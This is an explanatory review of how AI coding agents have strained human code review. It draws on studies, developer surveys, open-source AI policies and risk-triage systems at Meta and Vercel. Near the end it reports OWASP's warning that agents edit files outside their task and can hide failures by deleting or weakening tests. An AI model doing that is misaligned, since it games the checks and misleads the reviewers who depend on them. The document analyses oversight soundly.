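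Reviews took 58.5% longer once a reviewer had started, but that includes time when nobody was reading. Chen and Stratton's estimate of the labour going into review, which rose by 43.4%, is a better guide to effort. The number of changes rose by 35.7% and the number of lines by 44%, so labour rose by about 6% per change and did not rise per line. This is a rough comparison of separate estimates, but it suggests that reviewers kept up their effort per change rather than increasing it by half.

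AI reviewers may also have written some of the extra comments. Even if they wrote all the extra ones, people would still have written 72% of the total, which is consistent with Woodruff's statement that humans wrote most of the comments.

I think these results are good evidence that review did not collapse at the typical firm in the sample, and weak evidence that it got better at finding faults.

 

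The sample may also make the industry look better than it is because, as Woodruff suggests, firms that pay to track their engineering work are probably more disciplined than most.

Volume may explain the contrast with He and colleagues' company. At the Jellyfish firms, agents increased the number of changes by about a third, and the firms coped by moving people from writing code to reviewing it. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7%. At He and colleagues' company, the number of changes tripled. The two increases are not strictly comparable, because the increase of a third is an estimated effect of adopting agents, while the tripling is total growth from all causes. Still, a firm can plausibly shift enough labour to review a third more changes, but not three times as many.

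Average review times and comment counts can also hide a growing amount of code that no human reviews. At He and colleagues' company, changes labelled as AI-authored drew about 9% more human comments than the same author's other changes of similar size that month, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the end. But nearly a third of all changes had no human review.

Hiring more reviewers is difficult because they need time to learn the code. In Chen and Stratton's data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. A new employee can start approving changes in the first week but needs much longer to learn what a change must do to work with the rest of the program.

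### How much of the extra code reaches users

At the Jellyfish firms, pull requests rose by 35.7% but completed tasks by only 13.7%. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a wider gap among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The figures below, from the paper's 27 May 2026 version, show the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

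| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of edits) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the stages that still depend on people, including review. But the largest drop, from 17.3 times as many lines of code to 2.5 times as many pull requests, happens before a reviewer sees anything. The later drop may also have other causes. A team that releases monthly may keep that schedule and put more work into each release, which a count of releases would miss. The study also leaves out most software that companies build for internal use.

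Demirer and colleagues estimate how well extra AI output can stand in for human effort at the next stage, and find that it does so poorly. Their estimate is an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, which is an assumption for illustration, then

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

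Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Doubling both doubles output.

This gives companies a strong incentive to speed up review. Chen and Stratton project that software output will rise by 57.8% by 2031 and then level off if review continues at its current pace, but by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. Woodruff worries about how managers will respond to the second projection. Better tests and smaller changes could shorten the time to approval, but so could letting one model approve another's code, and approval times alone wouldn't show which had happened.

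## Remedies rated by 2,590 developers

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers at a large, unnamed multinational software company about reviewing code while tired, rushed or unable to get an explanation from its author, and which remedies had helped. Company records show how long a review took and how many comments it drew, but not whether the reviewer faced these problems.

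The researchers interviewed 24 developers for 50 minutes each. They found 17 by working down a list of the busiest reviewers in two large codebases, so the interviews mostly reflect heavy workloads. They then based a survey on the main themes and emailed it in July and August 2026 to 28,130 people who had recently commented on a change. Of these, 2,590 gave usable answers (9%) and 1,806 finished the survey (6%).

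Each question about workload or remedies went to only some of the 2,590 developers. One version of the survey covered problems and remedies, and another covered AI review. Only developers who had worked before AI-assisted authoring could compare before and after, and each of them saw only some of the comparisons.

| Topic | People who answered |
|---|---|
| Whether keeping up with reviews had become harder | 825 |
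| Other comparisons with the time before AI | 242 to 322 per question |
| Most helpful changes to workflow and organisation | 635 |
| Most helpful ways of using AI review | 942 |
| How often AI review causes particular problems | 963 to 1,214 per question |

The low response rate could distort the results more than these sample sizes do. For a figure of 56% from 322 people, the margin of error from chance alone is about five percentage points. But if only 30% of developers felt more drained by review than they used to, and they were three times as likely as the others to answer a survey about it, they would make up 56% of the respondents. The low response rate could also make the figure too low, since the most overloaded reviewers may have had no time to reply.

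### More strain, larger changes and fewer explanations

The table leaves out people who saw no difference.

| Compared with before AI-assisted authoring | Agreed, or more often | Disagreed, or less often |
|---|---|---|
| More mentally drained by review | 56% | 24% |
| Less patience and focus for review | 53% | 19% |
| Reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Harder to keep up with the volume | 56% | 22% |
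| Changes were too large | 60% | 13% |
| Felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Author could not explain a change when asked | 49% | 26% |
| Description lacked the context they needed | 20% | 47% |

These answers rely on memory, and people judge their own thoroughness badly, as the eye-tracking experiment with AI labels suggested. But developers answering an anonymous survey have little reason to exaggerate their carelessness, unless they resent the workload and want someone to know.

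The reported causes fit the growth in load that He and colleagues measured at another company. With larger changes, reviewers have to keep track of more code at once, and with longer queues, they switch more often between unrelated parts of the program. Code authors put pressure on reviewers, as do managers. One interviewee said of people in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another mentioned an expectation to merge three changes a week.

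When authors cannot explain their changes, reviewers have to work out the reasoning alone. One interviewee described asking why the author had not done something another way and being told that the AI had written it like that and the author had left it. Reviewers also can no longer read a careful colleague's code more lightly, as they used to. One said that every change now needs the scrutiny they would give an intern's.

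Descriptions improved over the same period (last row of the table). An AI tool can write a good description of a change that the developer submitting it does not understand, so a clear description is no longer much evidence that anyone has thought the change through.

Interviewees complained that the same mistakes kept coming back and that authors did not respect their time, while survey respondents more often said that both problems had become rarer. Newman and colleagues suggest that the interviewees' heavier workloads may explain part of this difference. If so, a company-wide average could look tolerable while the few people who do the most reviewing are struggling.

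### Which remedies developers preferred

The survey listed 14 changes to workflow or organisation and asked developers which they had used or seen used, and which two helped most. The table shows seven of the 14.

| Remedy | Used or seen in use | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors state their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
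| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Managers encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Changes must be ready before anyone reviews them | 41% | 15% |
| The team blocks changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |
| More people or hours for review | 31% | 11% |

None of these figures measures an effect on faults. A remedy can seem helpful because it makes reviewing faster or more pleasant, and Newman and colleagues warn that reported helpfulness does not demonstrate effectiveness. People could apparently vote for remedies they had never tried, since 635 voted although 13% of the 646 who answered the question about use had used none, so the ranking partly reflects what developers hope would help. Random voting would have given each remedy about 13%, so respondents clearly favoured the first three, but the survey is weak evidence for the order of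 the rest.

Author self-review is meant to remove mistakes before anyone else spends time on them. The author rereads the change or runs an AI reviewer on it, then fixes what turns up. Having authors run AI review before submission also came first in the separate ranking of ways to use AI review, and 69% had used this or seen it used. One engineering manager asks everyone on the team to run its review agent first, then asks an AI tool the same question after submission to see whether they did.

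Self-review probably removes the easy faults first, which limits the gain because the human reviewer would catch most of those anyway. For example, 200 changes might contain ten easy faults and ten hard ones, with the reviewer catching 90% of the easy faults and 30% of the hard ones. Self-review might remove eight of the easy faults but only one of the hard ones.

| | Easy faults left | Hard faults left | Reviewer's hit rate | Escaped faults |
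|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-review | 10 | 10 | 60% | 8.0 |
| Self-review | 2 | 9 | 41% | 6.5 |

The number of faults reaching the reviewer falls by 45%, but the number that escape falls by only 19%. The reviewer's hit rate also drops, although the reviewer's skill hasn't changed. A team that introduces self-review while measuring hit rates would have to compare faults of similar difficulty.

Stating intent gives the reviewer something to check the code against. AI tools often add things nobody requested, so one interviewee regularly asks authors whether they meant to include them, and often they didn't. Another has the team write a plan explaining the design and keep it with the change. The plan helps only if it records what a person decided. If an agent writes it after writing the code, the plan will probably match the code even if the code isn't what the author wanted.

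A readiness rule holds a change back from review until it builds, passes its tests and is unlikely to be rewritten. This saves reviewers from reading a version that the author will replace after the next round of automated comments. It does not make the final version easier to check, and a change with a subtle fault can meet every condition.

Blocking changes over a set size forces authors to divide them. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), an analysis of developers' online discussions, includes a post about reviewers who refuse any change of 500 lines or more. Dividing a change doesn't reduce the amount there is to read. An agent can split one into ten pieces in seconds, and the reviewer then has to work out how they fit together.

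More hours for review would let reviewers read at a reasonable pace, provided the hours come out of their other work. Interviewees thought that rewarding review might also improve what authors submit, because people who review regularly would be less likely to send colleagues changes they don't understand themselves.

Asked separately how they had adjusted their own reviewing, 34% of respondents said they had set aside more time for it and 30% said they had narrowed the part of the codebase they cover. Reviewers with a narrower assignment spend less time learning unfamiliar code, but fewer people then understand each part. These two options ranked near the top of eight, with estimated chances of 16% and 15% that a developer would put them first. An even split would give each option 12.5%, and the margins of error are about five points, so the results don't show that either is better than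 average.

### AI review seemed to help, but did not ease the load

Most respondents thought AI had made their reviewing better (78%, against 4% who thought it was worse) and faster (68%, against 11% who thought it was slower). But those who used AI more, or saw more of its comments, did not find it easier to keep up. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who did not.

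This is probably because overloaded reviewers have more reason to try AI review, not because it slows people down. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day. Both findings can also be true at once. If AI makes each review 20% quicker but the number of changes doubles, total review time still rises by 60%.

Comparing AI users with non-users could also miss a real benefit. Almost all respondents (93%) had seen an AI reviewer comment on changes they were reviewing. If those comments lead authors to fix faults early, colleagues who never use AI also have less to do, and the difference between the two groups shrinks.

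AI review also creates work. Of the respondents, 54% said its comments missed important problems at least half the time, 53% said they were too wordy or complex that often, and 28% said the same about comments being hard or slow to verify. One interviewee described code authors following comments that sound sensible but are wrong, which adds new faults to the code. This is a commission error by the author, and a reviewer who sees that the author has dealt with the comment may not look at it again.

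Of the developers, 46% worried at least half the time that, after relying on AI review, they had not examined a change closely enough themselves. Their worry does not show that they had missed anything, and the reviewers most at risk may be those who never worry. But the experiment with GPT-4's reviews gives some reason to take the worry seriously, because people who started from those reviews found few of the planted problems that GPT-4 had missed.

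Participants offered no remedy for this. The survey listed 14 ways to improve AI review, drawn largely from the interviews, and most concerned the accuracy of the comments. More accurate comments could make over-reliance worse if people respond to them as they do to other reliable automation. The survey did not ask about inspecting a change before opening the AI's comments, which researchers have proposed for programmers and radiologists. Having developers run the AI review on their own changes might have a similar benefit if its comments are gone before the reviewer starts. But a reviewer who knows the change has already passed an AI review could relax for that reason.

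### The same complaints outside one company

Developers describe a similar chain of events in the 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads that Agarwal and colleagues analysed with the help of language models. A heavier load makes people skim and wears down their willingness to review well. The researchers suggest this may become a vicious circle, in which people who review shallowly understand the code less well and are then less able to review the next change.

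The company survey supports the first part of this account better than it supports the vicious circle. In the survey, 43% of respondents agreed that review had become less valuable for maintaining their understanding of the code, and 38% disagreed, a difference that could be due to chance. But people may not notice that they understand less until something breaks. Agarwal and colleagues present the whole account as claims for others to test, and acknowledge that online writing over-represents vocal early adopters and may be partly AI-generated.

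*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) focuses on incentives. It draws on 1,154 online posts from discussions where developers used the phrase "AI slop", so a high share of complaints is expected. The paper compares reviewers' time to a shared pasture. Each contributor gains from submitting one more change, for example by improving a public profile or claiming a bug bounty, while reviewers have to do the work of checking it.

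*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries, in which 77.8% said they had more changes to review since AI-written changes became common in their projects. One respondent called it unfair and unsustainable if AI saves the author ten minutes but takes an hour of the reviewer's time.

Many of these reviewers had responded by setting conditions. Before reviewing an AI-written change, 66.5% wanted it to pass its tests and 56.9% wanted a clear description or statement of intent. Vague or generic AI-written descriptions made 64.9% of reviewers more likely to postpone or skip a review, and 51.0% said the same about very large changes that the author had not broken down. These conditions closely resemble the company's readiness rules, intent statements and size blocks, which suggests that demand for them is not limited to one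 employer. Some respondents also wanted to limit how many AI-written changes one contributor could have open at once.

The same people said they were stricter with AI-written code. If a tidy-up was not supposed to change the program's behaviour and had passed its tests, 52.3% would probably accept it from a person without further explanation, but only 19.7% would accept it from an AI. The real gap may be smaller, because the question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned human explanation. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same survey that 43.9% would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

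Those answers seem to conflict with the behavior of the GitHub reviewers who approved more of the agents' changes over time. The two groups may differ, or the agents' code may have improved enough to satisfy strict reviewers. Being strict is also easy in a questionnaire, where rejecting a change does not leave a colleague waiting.

### Open-source projects that limit contributions

When the author and reviewer are colleagues, the same company pays for the author's ten minutes and the reviewer's hour, so a manager can decide whether the exchange is worthwhile. In open source, the author may be a stranger and the reviewer a volunteer. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, examined 294 widely used projects and found that the share of one-time contributors' changes that projects merged in 2025 was 18% below what earlier trends predicted. The changes may have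 been worse or reviewers may have become stricter, and AI was not the only thing that changed that year.

*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classified 281 AI policies, mostly from popular projects, and found that 83.3% allow AI-written code and 14.9% forbid it. Two-thirds require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, understanding or testing the code, and about half require contributors to disclose AI use.

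LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy* requires contributors to read and review AI output before asking anyone else to. LLVM is a collection of tools for building compilers, the programs that translate code into a form computers can run. Contributors may use any AI tool, but they must label substantial AI-written content and be able to answer questions about their work. The policy strongly recommends that they write the description themselves, which might restore some of its value as evidence of understanding. It also bans AI on tasks reserved for beginners, because those tasks are meant to help them learn the code.

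LLVM's central rule is that a contribution must be worth more to the project than the time reviewers spend on it. When a change seems to fail this test, maintainers (the people who run the project) paste in a standard reply asking the author to justify it. If the change does not improve, they can have the discussion locked. This lets a reviewer stop after a minute instead of spending an hour writing comments.

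An early draft would have limited newcomers to 150 lines of code, not counting tests, but its author moved away from it after community feedback, according to the Linux news site It's FOSS. The final policy has no fixed limit and leaves the decision to maintainers, on the grounds that size, complexity and usefulness are "impossible to weigh objectively". That avoids blocking long but simple changes, but a maintainer has to look at each one.

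The game engine project Godot announced firmer limits on 30 June 2026, according to Outlook Respawn (2026). Godot (2026) says the number of changes has grown while the number of people able to review them has not. Anyone with three or fewer merged changes will need permission before submitting a new feature or a major reorganisation of the code. Contributors must write all substantial code themselves and may use AI only for menial tasks, such as completing a line.

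Godot's reasons include morale as well as time. Volunteers put up with tedious reviewing partly because they are teaching someone who may later become a maintainer, and they lose that reward if the author just passes their comments to a machine. In the company survey, 62% said reviewing felt less like mentoring than before, and 19% disagreed.

A limit based on past merges is easy to enforce but a rough test of understanding. Someone could reach four merged changes by correcting spelling mistakes, while an expert who is new to Godot must ask permission. The practitioners surveyed by Rahman, Alam and colleagues cared more about how newcomers behaved during the current review. 82.4% of them gave heavy weight to a professional response to initial feedback, compared with 23.4% for an active GitHub profile. But a maintainer can judge that response only after starting a review, while Godot's rule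 can save reviewers' time because it applies before anyone reads the code.

Afroz and colleagues warn that projects tend to choose defences that take little effort, and that these can become so rigid that newcomers cannot join. The web browser project Ladybird has already stopped accepting outside code. *Changing How We Develop Ladybird* (Kling, 2026) announced that only maintainers could submit changes from 5 June 2026 and that the project would close all public submissions still waiting. Kling explains that a substantial piece of work used to be reasonable evidence of good faith because it took substantial effort, but that this is no longer true because of AI. Outsiders can still report bugs and discuss designs, but the project will have to find another way to learn whom it can trust with the code.

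## Choosing which changes a person reads: risk scores and random samples

A company cannot turn away its own engineers' changes as an open-source project can turn away a stranger's, but it can stop asking people to read all of them. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this. Over a year, the lines of code in each change rose by 105.9% and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Coding agents accounted for more than 80% of that second increase. If the first figure is an average, each developer was producing about 3.1 times as much code for others to review. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

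Meta's answer was risk triage, which means deciding from a change's estimated risk how much human review it gets.

### How Meta's system decides

Meta's RADAR system first excludes some changes, including those to open-source code and to code covered by US financial reporting law. A language model trained on Meta's past changes then estimates how likely each remaining change is to cause an incident in the live service. The score is a percentile, so a threshold of 20 lets through the 20% of changes rated least risky.

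A second model then reads the code and sorts what the change does into safe categories, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and risky ones, such as introducing a logic error or a security hole. It approves the change only if it finds nothing risky and rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or more. A change that fails any of these checks goes to a person.

| Source of the change | Usual risk threshold | Human review if it passes |
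|---|---|---|
| A fixed script that makes the same edit everywhere | Not scored | None, because people vetted the script |
| An agent following instructions with a good safety record | Safest 50% | None |
| Other AI tools | Safest 20% | None |
| A person | Safest 5% | After merging, or none if the change passes stricter checks |

Changes made under an agent's set of instructions can merge without review only if that set has gone 60 days without causing an incident, with few reverts and few rejections by people. Meta also caps each set at between 10 and 2,000 merged changes a day, which limits the damage if a set is faulty. Approved automated changes wait before merging so that a person can still reject them. Human authors can always choose to wait for a reviewer. Each division sets its own thresholds, and one effectively ignores the risk score for automated changes and relies on the second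 model.

### Fewer incidents, but among safer changes

By the time the paper came out, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Engineers reverted RADAR's changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and RADAR's changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of others.

These ratios are weak evidence of whether people would have caught more problems. RADAR picks changes because they look safe, so they should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. A fair test would send a random half of the eligible changes to people, but Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes at random. Their rates also appear to cover every change that RADAR reviewed, including those it then passed to a person. Experts examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, but the paper does not give the number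 of incidents.

Meta also relaxed its threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. RADAR now approves 60.31% of eligible changes, and Adams and colleagues conclude that the relaxation increased automation without making it less safe. They give no approval, revert or incident rates from before the relaxation, so readers cannot check this. They also report that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%". A time cannot fall by more than 100%, so this probably means that human-reviewed changes took three or four times as long as those RADAR approved.

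Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk-score threshold that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would contain the remaining 40% of incident-causing changes. The AI in the Swedish breast screening trial separated its cases better, since the 7% of mammograms with the highest score contained 85% of the cancers found.

### Two labels at Vercel

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a simpler rule. Vercel, which hosts websites, had found that people approved more than half of the changes to its largest codebase without a comment. It now has a language model label each change high or low risk. Changes to logins, payments, security or infrastructure count as high risk and need a person's approval. Any change to 100 or more files is automatically high risk. Low-risk changes, which include those to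 styling, documentation or tests, can merge without approval from a person.

The model must quote lines from the change before it assigns a risk label, and it assigns "low" if it finds no evidence of risk. This ties the label to the code, but when a permission check is missing, there is no line to quote. The model labels 92% of security changes high risk, so about one in 12 could be merged without a person reading it.

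Vercel first ran the model silently, then showed its labels to engineers, and only then let low-risk changes skip review. It had decided in advance to stop the experiment if the revert rate exceeded 5.1%, three times the normal rate. This limit was loose, because low-risk changes that people reviewed had a revert rate of 0.39% (two of 513), and the rate among unreviewed ones could have been ten times higher without ending the experiment. Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review. They could still ask for a review of any change, though, so the reviewed and unreviewed changes may have differed from the start.

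The typical reviewer's load fell from 13 changes a week to just over five. Reviewers raised a security concern in 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%. This fits the finding from baggage screening that people detect a larger share of targets when targets are common, though the high-risk label may also have prompted reviewers to think about security. Vercel counted 11.9% of high-risk changes as rubber-stamped, barely down from 12.4%. The only rollback linked to an incident involved a change that the model had labelled high risk and a person had approved.

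### Telling reviewers about the risk

A risk score can also guide the people who still review. Yu, Cogo and colleagues (2024), in *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, tested Gherald, a prototype that shows reviewers how experienced a change's author is and how often the affected code has had bugs. For each file, it calculates

risk = log(changes + 2) × (bugs + 1) / (changes − bugs + 1)

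where both counts give more weight to recent events. A file with eight changes and three bugs scores six times as high as one with eight changes and no bugs. Gherald does not point to any particular fault.

Each of the 48 participants ranked three small changes from a public Java project by risk, then reviewed them. Two of the three changes in each set contained faults that the project later fixed. The first row of the table shows how well participants' rankings matched the actual fault density, where 1 is a perfect match.

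| Average | With Gherald (26 people) | Without (22 people) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk awareness | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.012 |
| Share of known faults found | 30% | 12% | 0.03 |
| Known faults found per hour | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.0503 |

The improvements in risk awareness and in the share of faults found were statistically significant, while the improvement in speed narrowly missed the 0.05 limit. But the evidence that people found more faults is fragile. The researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect only a difference in the tool's favour. Ordinary two-sided tests would roughly double the *p*-values, and only risk awareness would still be significant. The researchers had also planned for 106 participants, and excluded 42 of the 90 who finished, for reasons such as taking unusually long.

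The researchers counted only known faults, not false alarms, so Gherald may just have made participants more suspicious. The experiment also did not test how reviewers treat a faulty change that gets a low score. A low score could make them less careful, given how radiologists responded to an AI that had missed a cancer.

Meta tested a stronger measure on the riskiest 5% of its changes in a randomised trial, which Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues describe in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*. The review tool assigned an extra reviewer, who knew the code or the author's work, to about half of 15,794 changes. If a change carried a warning, its author had to resolve it or give a reason for trying to merge anyway.

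Reviewers of these changes wrote 6.2% more comments, and authors abandoned 13% more changes. The number of changes whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.6%, while the time from submission to merging rose by only 0.45%. Because the trial was randomised, the extra reviewer and the warning very probably caused these differences, but none of them is a count of faults. Authors could avoid the extra review by reworking a change until its score fell, which may have lowered the score without making the change safer. Reviewers' active reading time rose by about 1%, which is very little if it includes the extra person's reading.

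### Risk triage step by step

Suppose a team receives 1,000 changes a month.

1. Software gives each change a risk score before anyone reads it.
2. The team sets thresholds. The 500 changes with the lowest scores need only automated checks, the next 450 need one reviewer and the top 50 need two.
3. The review tool assigns the reviewers and blocks the merge until they approve.
4. When something breaks, engineers trace the failure to the change that caused it and look up its score. They then adjust the thresholds, retrain the model or put that kind of change on a list that always needs a person.

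Companies disagree most about how to score risk. Rewind, which backs up other companies' data, grades changes by what its AI reviewers find in them, not by their size. North (2026), in *Review is the bottleneck now*, gives the example of a 12-line change that adds an index to a database table with 50 million rows. That change could lock the table and take the service down, whereas 3,000 lines regenerated by a program may be harmless. Customer.io, which makes messaging software, starts from size and the number of components affected. According to Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, it then raises the grade for sensitive areas such as logins. It considers the quality of the tests only after that, because good tests make a complicated change more trustworthy but don't make it simpler.

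Ona, which sells coding agents, combines these approaches. It treats a change as low risk only if it has fewer than 1,000 lines and doesn't touch any of five sensitive areas, including databases and logins. Stark (2026) writes in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* that authors are not allowed to classify their own changes, because they would have a reason to call them safe. Ona chose its criteria by looking for changes where the human reviewer had added nothing beyond approval. That is a risky way to find safe changes, because reviewers also add nothing when they miss a fault.

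Rewind tested its system on changes that the AI had approved and a person also reviewed. The two agreed about 99% of the time, but a person who approved everything would have agreed every time. The reviewers could also see the AI's verdict, so their judgments were not independent.

Rewind has published the most about the fourth step. Its software links every incident report to the change involved and shows whether an AI approved that change. North reports no incidents involving AI-approved changes, but the AI had been approving changes for only a week.

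### Faults in the unread group

The main weakness of risk triage is that nobody looks for faults in the changes it marks as safe, and only some of those faults will cause an incident that someone traces back to the change.

Suppose a risk score doesn't predict faults, so the 500 changes above the threshold and the 500 below it each contain ten serious faults. Reviewers read the high-risk group and find six of its ten faults, and one of the remaining four later causes a visible failure. Nobody reads the low-risk group, where a quarter of the faults, two or three, cause a visible failure. The team would record seven faults in the high-risk group and two or three in the low-risk group. A model retrained on those records would continue to rate the same kinds of changes as high-risk.

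A model trained only on incidents, like Meta's, avoids this error because an incident counts whether or not anyone reviewed the change. But it learns nothing about faults that don't cause incidents. To find out how common those faults are, the team has to re-read a random sample of low-risk changes. If engineers re-read only the changes that worry them, they will learn little about the ones that looked fine.

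### How many to re-read

If a share *p* of the low-risk changes has a serious fault, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when

*n* ≈ 3 / *p*

If someone re-reads *n* changes and none is seriously faulty, the team can be 95% confident that the rate of serious faults is below about 3/*n*. To show that it is below 1%, the team needs to re-read about 300 changes.

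This assumes that the second reader finds every fault. If the reader finds only a share *h*, the team needs

*n* ≈ 3 / (*h* × *p*)

With a hit rate of 60%, showing a rate below 1% takes about 500 changes.

| Fault rate to rule out | Reader finds every fault | Reader finds 60% | Reader finds 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 100 | 200 |
| 1% | 300 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

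Even 60% may be optimistic, since programmers did worse in most of the experiments with known faults, and faults should be rarer here. Adding a few planted faults to the sample would let the team estimate *h*. The second reader also should not know which changes are from the low-risk group.

An absence of reverts proves little about the rate of serious faults. Vercel had no reverts among 671 unreviewed changes, so by the same formula its revert rate is probably below 0.45% (the company's own formula gives 0.6%). If only one serious fault in five leads to a revert, *h* is 0.2, and the rate of serious faults could be as high as 2.2%. Bates reports no production incidents after 500 AI approvals, which limits the incident rate to about 0.6% but leaves the fault rate unknown.

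One fault in the sample does not show that triage has failed. If one low-risk change in 500 is faulty, a sample of 300 has a 55% chance of containing no faults. A team that finds one fault can still calculate an upper limit on the fault rate, which is about 4.7/*n* instead of the 3/*n* used when there are none. For 300 changes, that is 1.6%, assuming the reader misses nothing.

Re-reading 500 changes at 15 minutes each takes 125 hours, and a larger company can collect that many sooner. RADAR has reviewed up to 25,000 changes in a day, so 500 would be 2% of a busy day at Meta. In Vercel's codebase, about 230 changes a week skip review, and re-reading a tenth of them would take five months to reach 500. By then the company may have switched to a new coding model, and the early part of the sample would no longer represent the code its agents write.

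### Which changes to sample, and when

The simplest method is uniform sampling, which gives every low-risk change the same chance of being re-read. Risk-weighted sampling picks more of the changes that scored just below the threshold, where faults should be more common. Suppose a team has 10,000 low-risk changes. Of these, 2,000 have middling scores and 2% of them are faulty, while 8,000 have very low scores and 0.25% of them are faulty. Suppose also that the team can re-read 500 changes and that its reader finds every fault in them.

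| | Uniform | Risk-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Re-read from the 2,000 middling scores | 100 | 400 |
| Re-read from the 8,000 very low scores | 400 | 100 |
| Faults the team can expect to find | 3 | 8 |
| Limit for the very low scores if the reader finds no faults there | 0.75% | 3% |

Risk-weighted sampling finds more faults for the same work, provided the score is roughly right. But it is a poor way to check the score, because it includes few of the changes that the model rates least risky. It also makes the estimated total number of faults less stable. Each very-low-score change in the weighted sample represents 80 such changes, so a single fault there would add 80 to the estimate, compared with 20 under uniform sampling. A team that has just started triage should therefore sample uniformly, and could sample more heavily near the threshold once it has some evidence that the score works.

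A team can also sample by reviewer, re-reading a fixed number of the changes each person has approved to see whether anyone is approving without looking. But 500 re-reads shared among 20 reviewers is only 25 each. If 10% of incoming changes are faulty, 25 approvals from a reviewer who approves everything will contain 2.5 faulty changes on average, while 25 from a careful reviewer who catches 60% of faults will contain about one. Chance can easily hide that difference, so the results, like those from planted faults, are more informative about the team than about individuals.

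The team can do the second reading before or after merging. Reading before merging lets the team fix faults before they reach users, but a sample catches very few of them. If people re-read 5% of low-risk changes and find 60% of the faults in those changes, they stop 3% of the faults in the whole group. Reading after merging measures the fault rate just as well, doesn't delay anyone, and lets the reader look at how the code has behaved in use. A change that the team could not undo, such as one that deletes customer records, should get a full review before merging instead of being left to random sampling.

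Meta's deferred review also takes place after merging, but it covers a specific group of changes instead of a random sample. These are human-written changes that passed RADAR's first set of checks but not the stricter set. Changes that pass both sets get no human review, so the deferred reviews provide no direct evidence about the changes Meta considers safest.

### Sampling rules and workload caps in use

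Rewind's published sampling rule applies to its AI reviewer's comments rather than to code changes. Each quarter, the company reviews a sample of these comments, along with revert rates and incidents. Reading the comments can show that the AI has started to raise trivial points, but it won't reveal faults in code the AI didn't comment on. North does not give the sample's size or any results.

The accounts from Meta, Vercel, Ona and Customer.io don't mention having a person read a random sample of unreviewed changes. Neither does Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*, which reports that AI approves more than 19% of the customer service software company's changes with no human reviewer. People at Vercel still reviewed 43% of low-risk changes, but they chose which ones to review and left no comment on 70% of those. Randomly sampling low-risk code for human review is still a proposal,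 and no software team has published results from it.

Similarly, none of the six companies reports a cap on how many changes or lines one person reviews, so there are no results to compare with the time limit for airport screeners. SmartBear's limits on lines and hours are a vendor's advice, Meta's daily caps apply to agents, and the lower load at Vercel resulted from triage, not from a limit the company set.

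A daily cap on reviews would also force a team to decide how much risk to accept. Ten reviewers limited to five changes each can read 50 a day. If 100 changes arrive, they can read the riskier half. If agents then double the number to 200, they can read only the riskiest quarter, and the next-riskiest quarter merges unread although nobody has found it to be safe. The team could instead let the queue grow, add reviewers or limit how many changes its agents submit. Re-reading also counts toward the 50. Re-reading five changes a day would use a tenth of the reviewers' capacity and take 100 working days to reach 500 changes.

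## Rules that require a human reviewer, and firms that removed one

Merging changes that no person has read, as Meta and Vercel do, goes against published security advice. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guides to writing secure software, tells teams in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* not to deploy AI-generated code unless a human has reviewed and approved it, and does not accept an AI reviewer's approval as a substitute. The cheat sheet also requires every AI-written change to have a human owner who is responsible for its correctness, security and maintenance.

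Agents often edit files that nobody asked them to touch, and a reviewer who has just read the description may look only for the requested change. OWASP calls this the most common failure in reviewing agents' work, though it gives no figures, and recommends automatic warnings about files outside the task. It also says a person should check every AI-written change to a test, because an agent can hide a failure by deleting the test or weakening what it checks.

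An approval is supposed to show that the developer has read and understood the change, but approving it without reading it leaves the same record. The guidance also doesn't clearly call for a second person, so a developer could instruct an agent, read the result, approve it and become its owner without involving a colleague.

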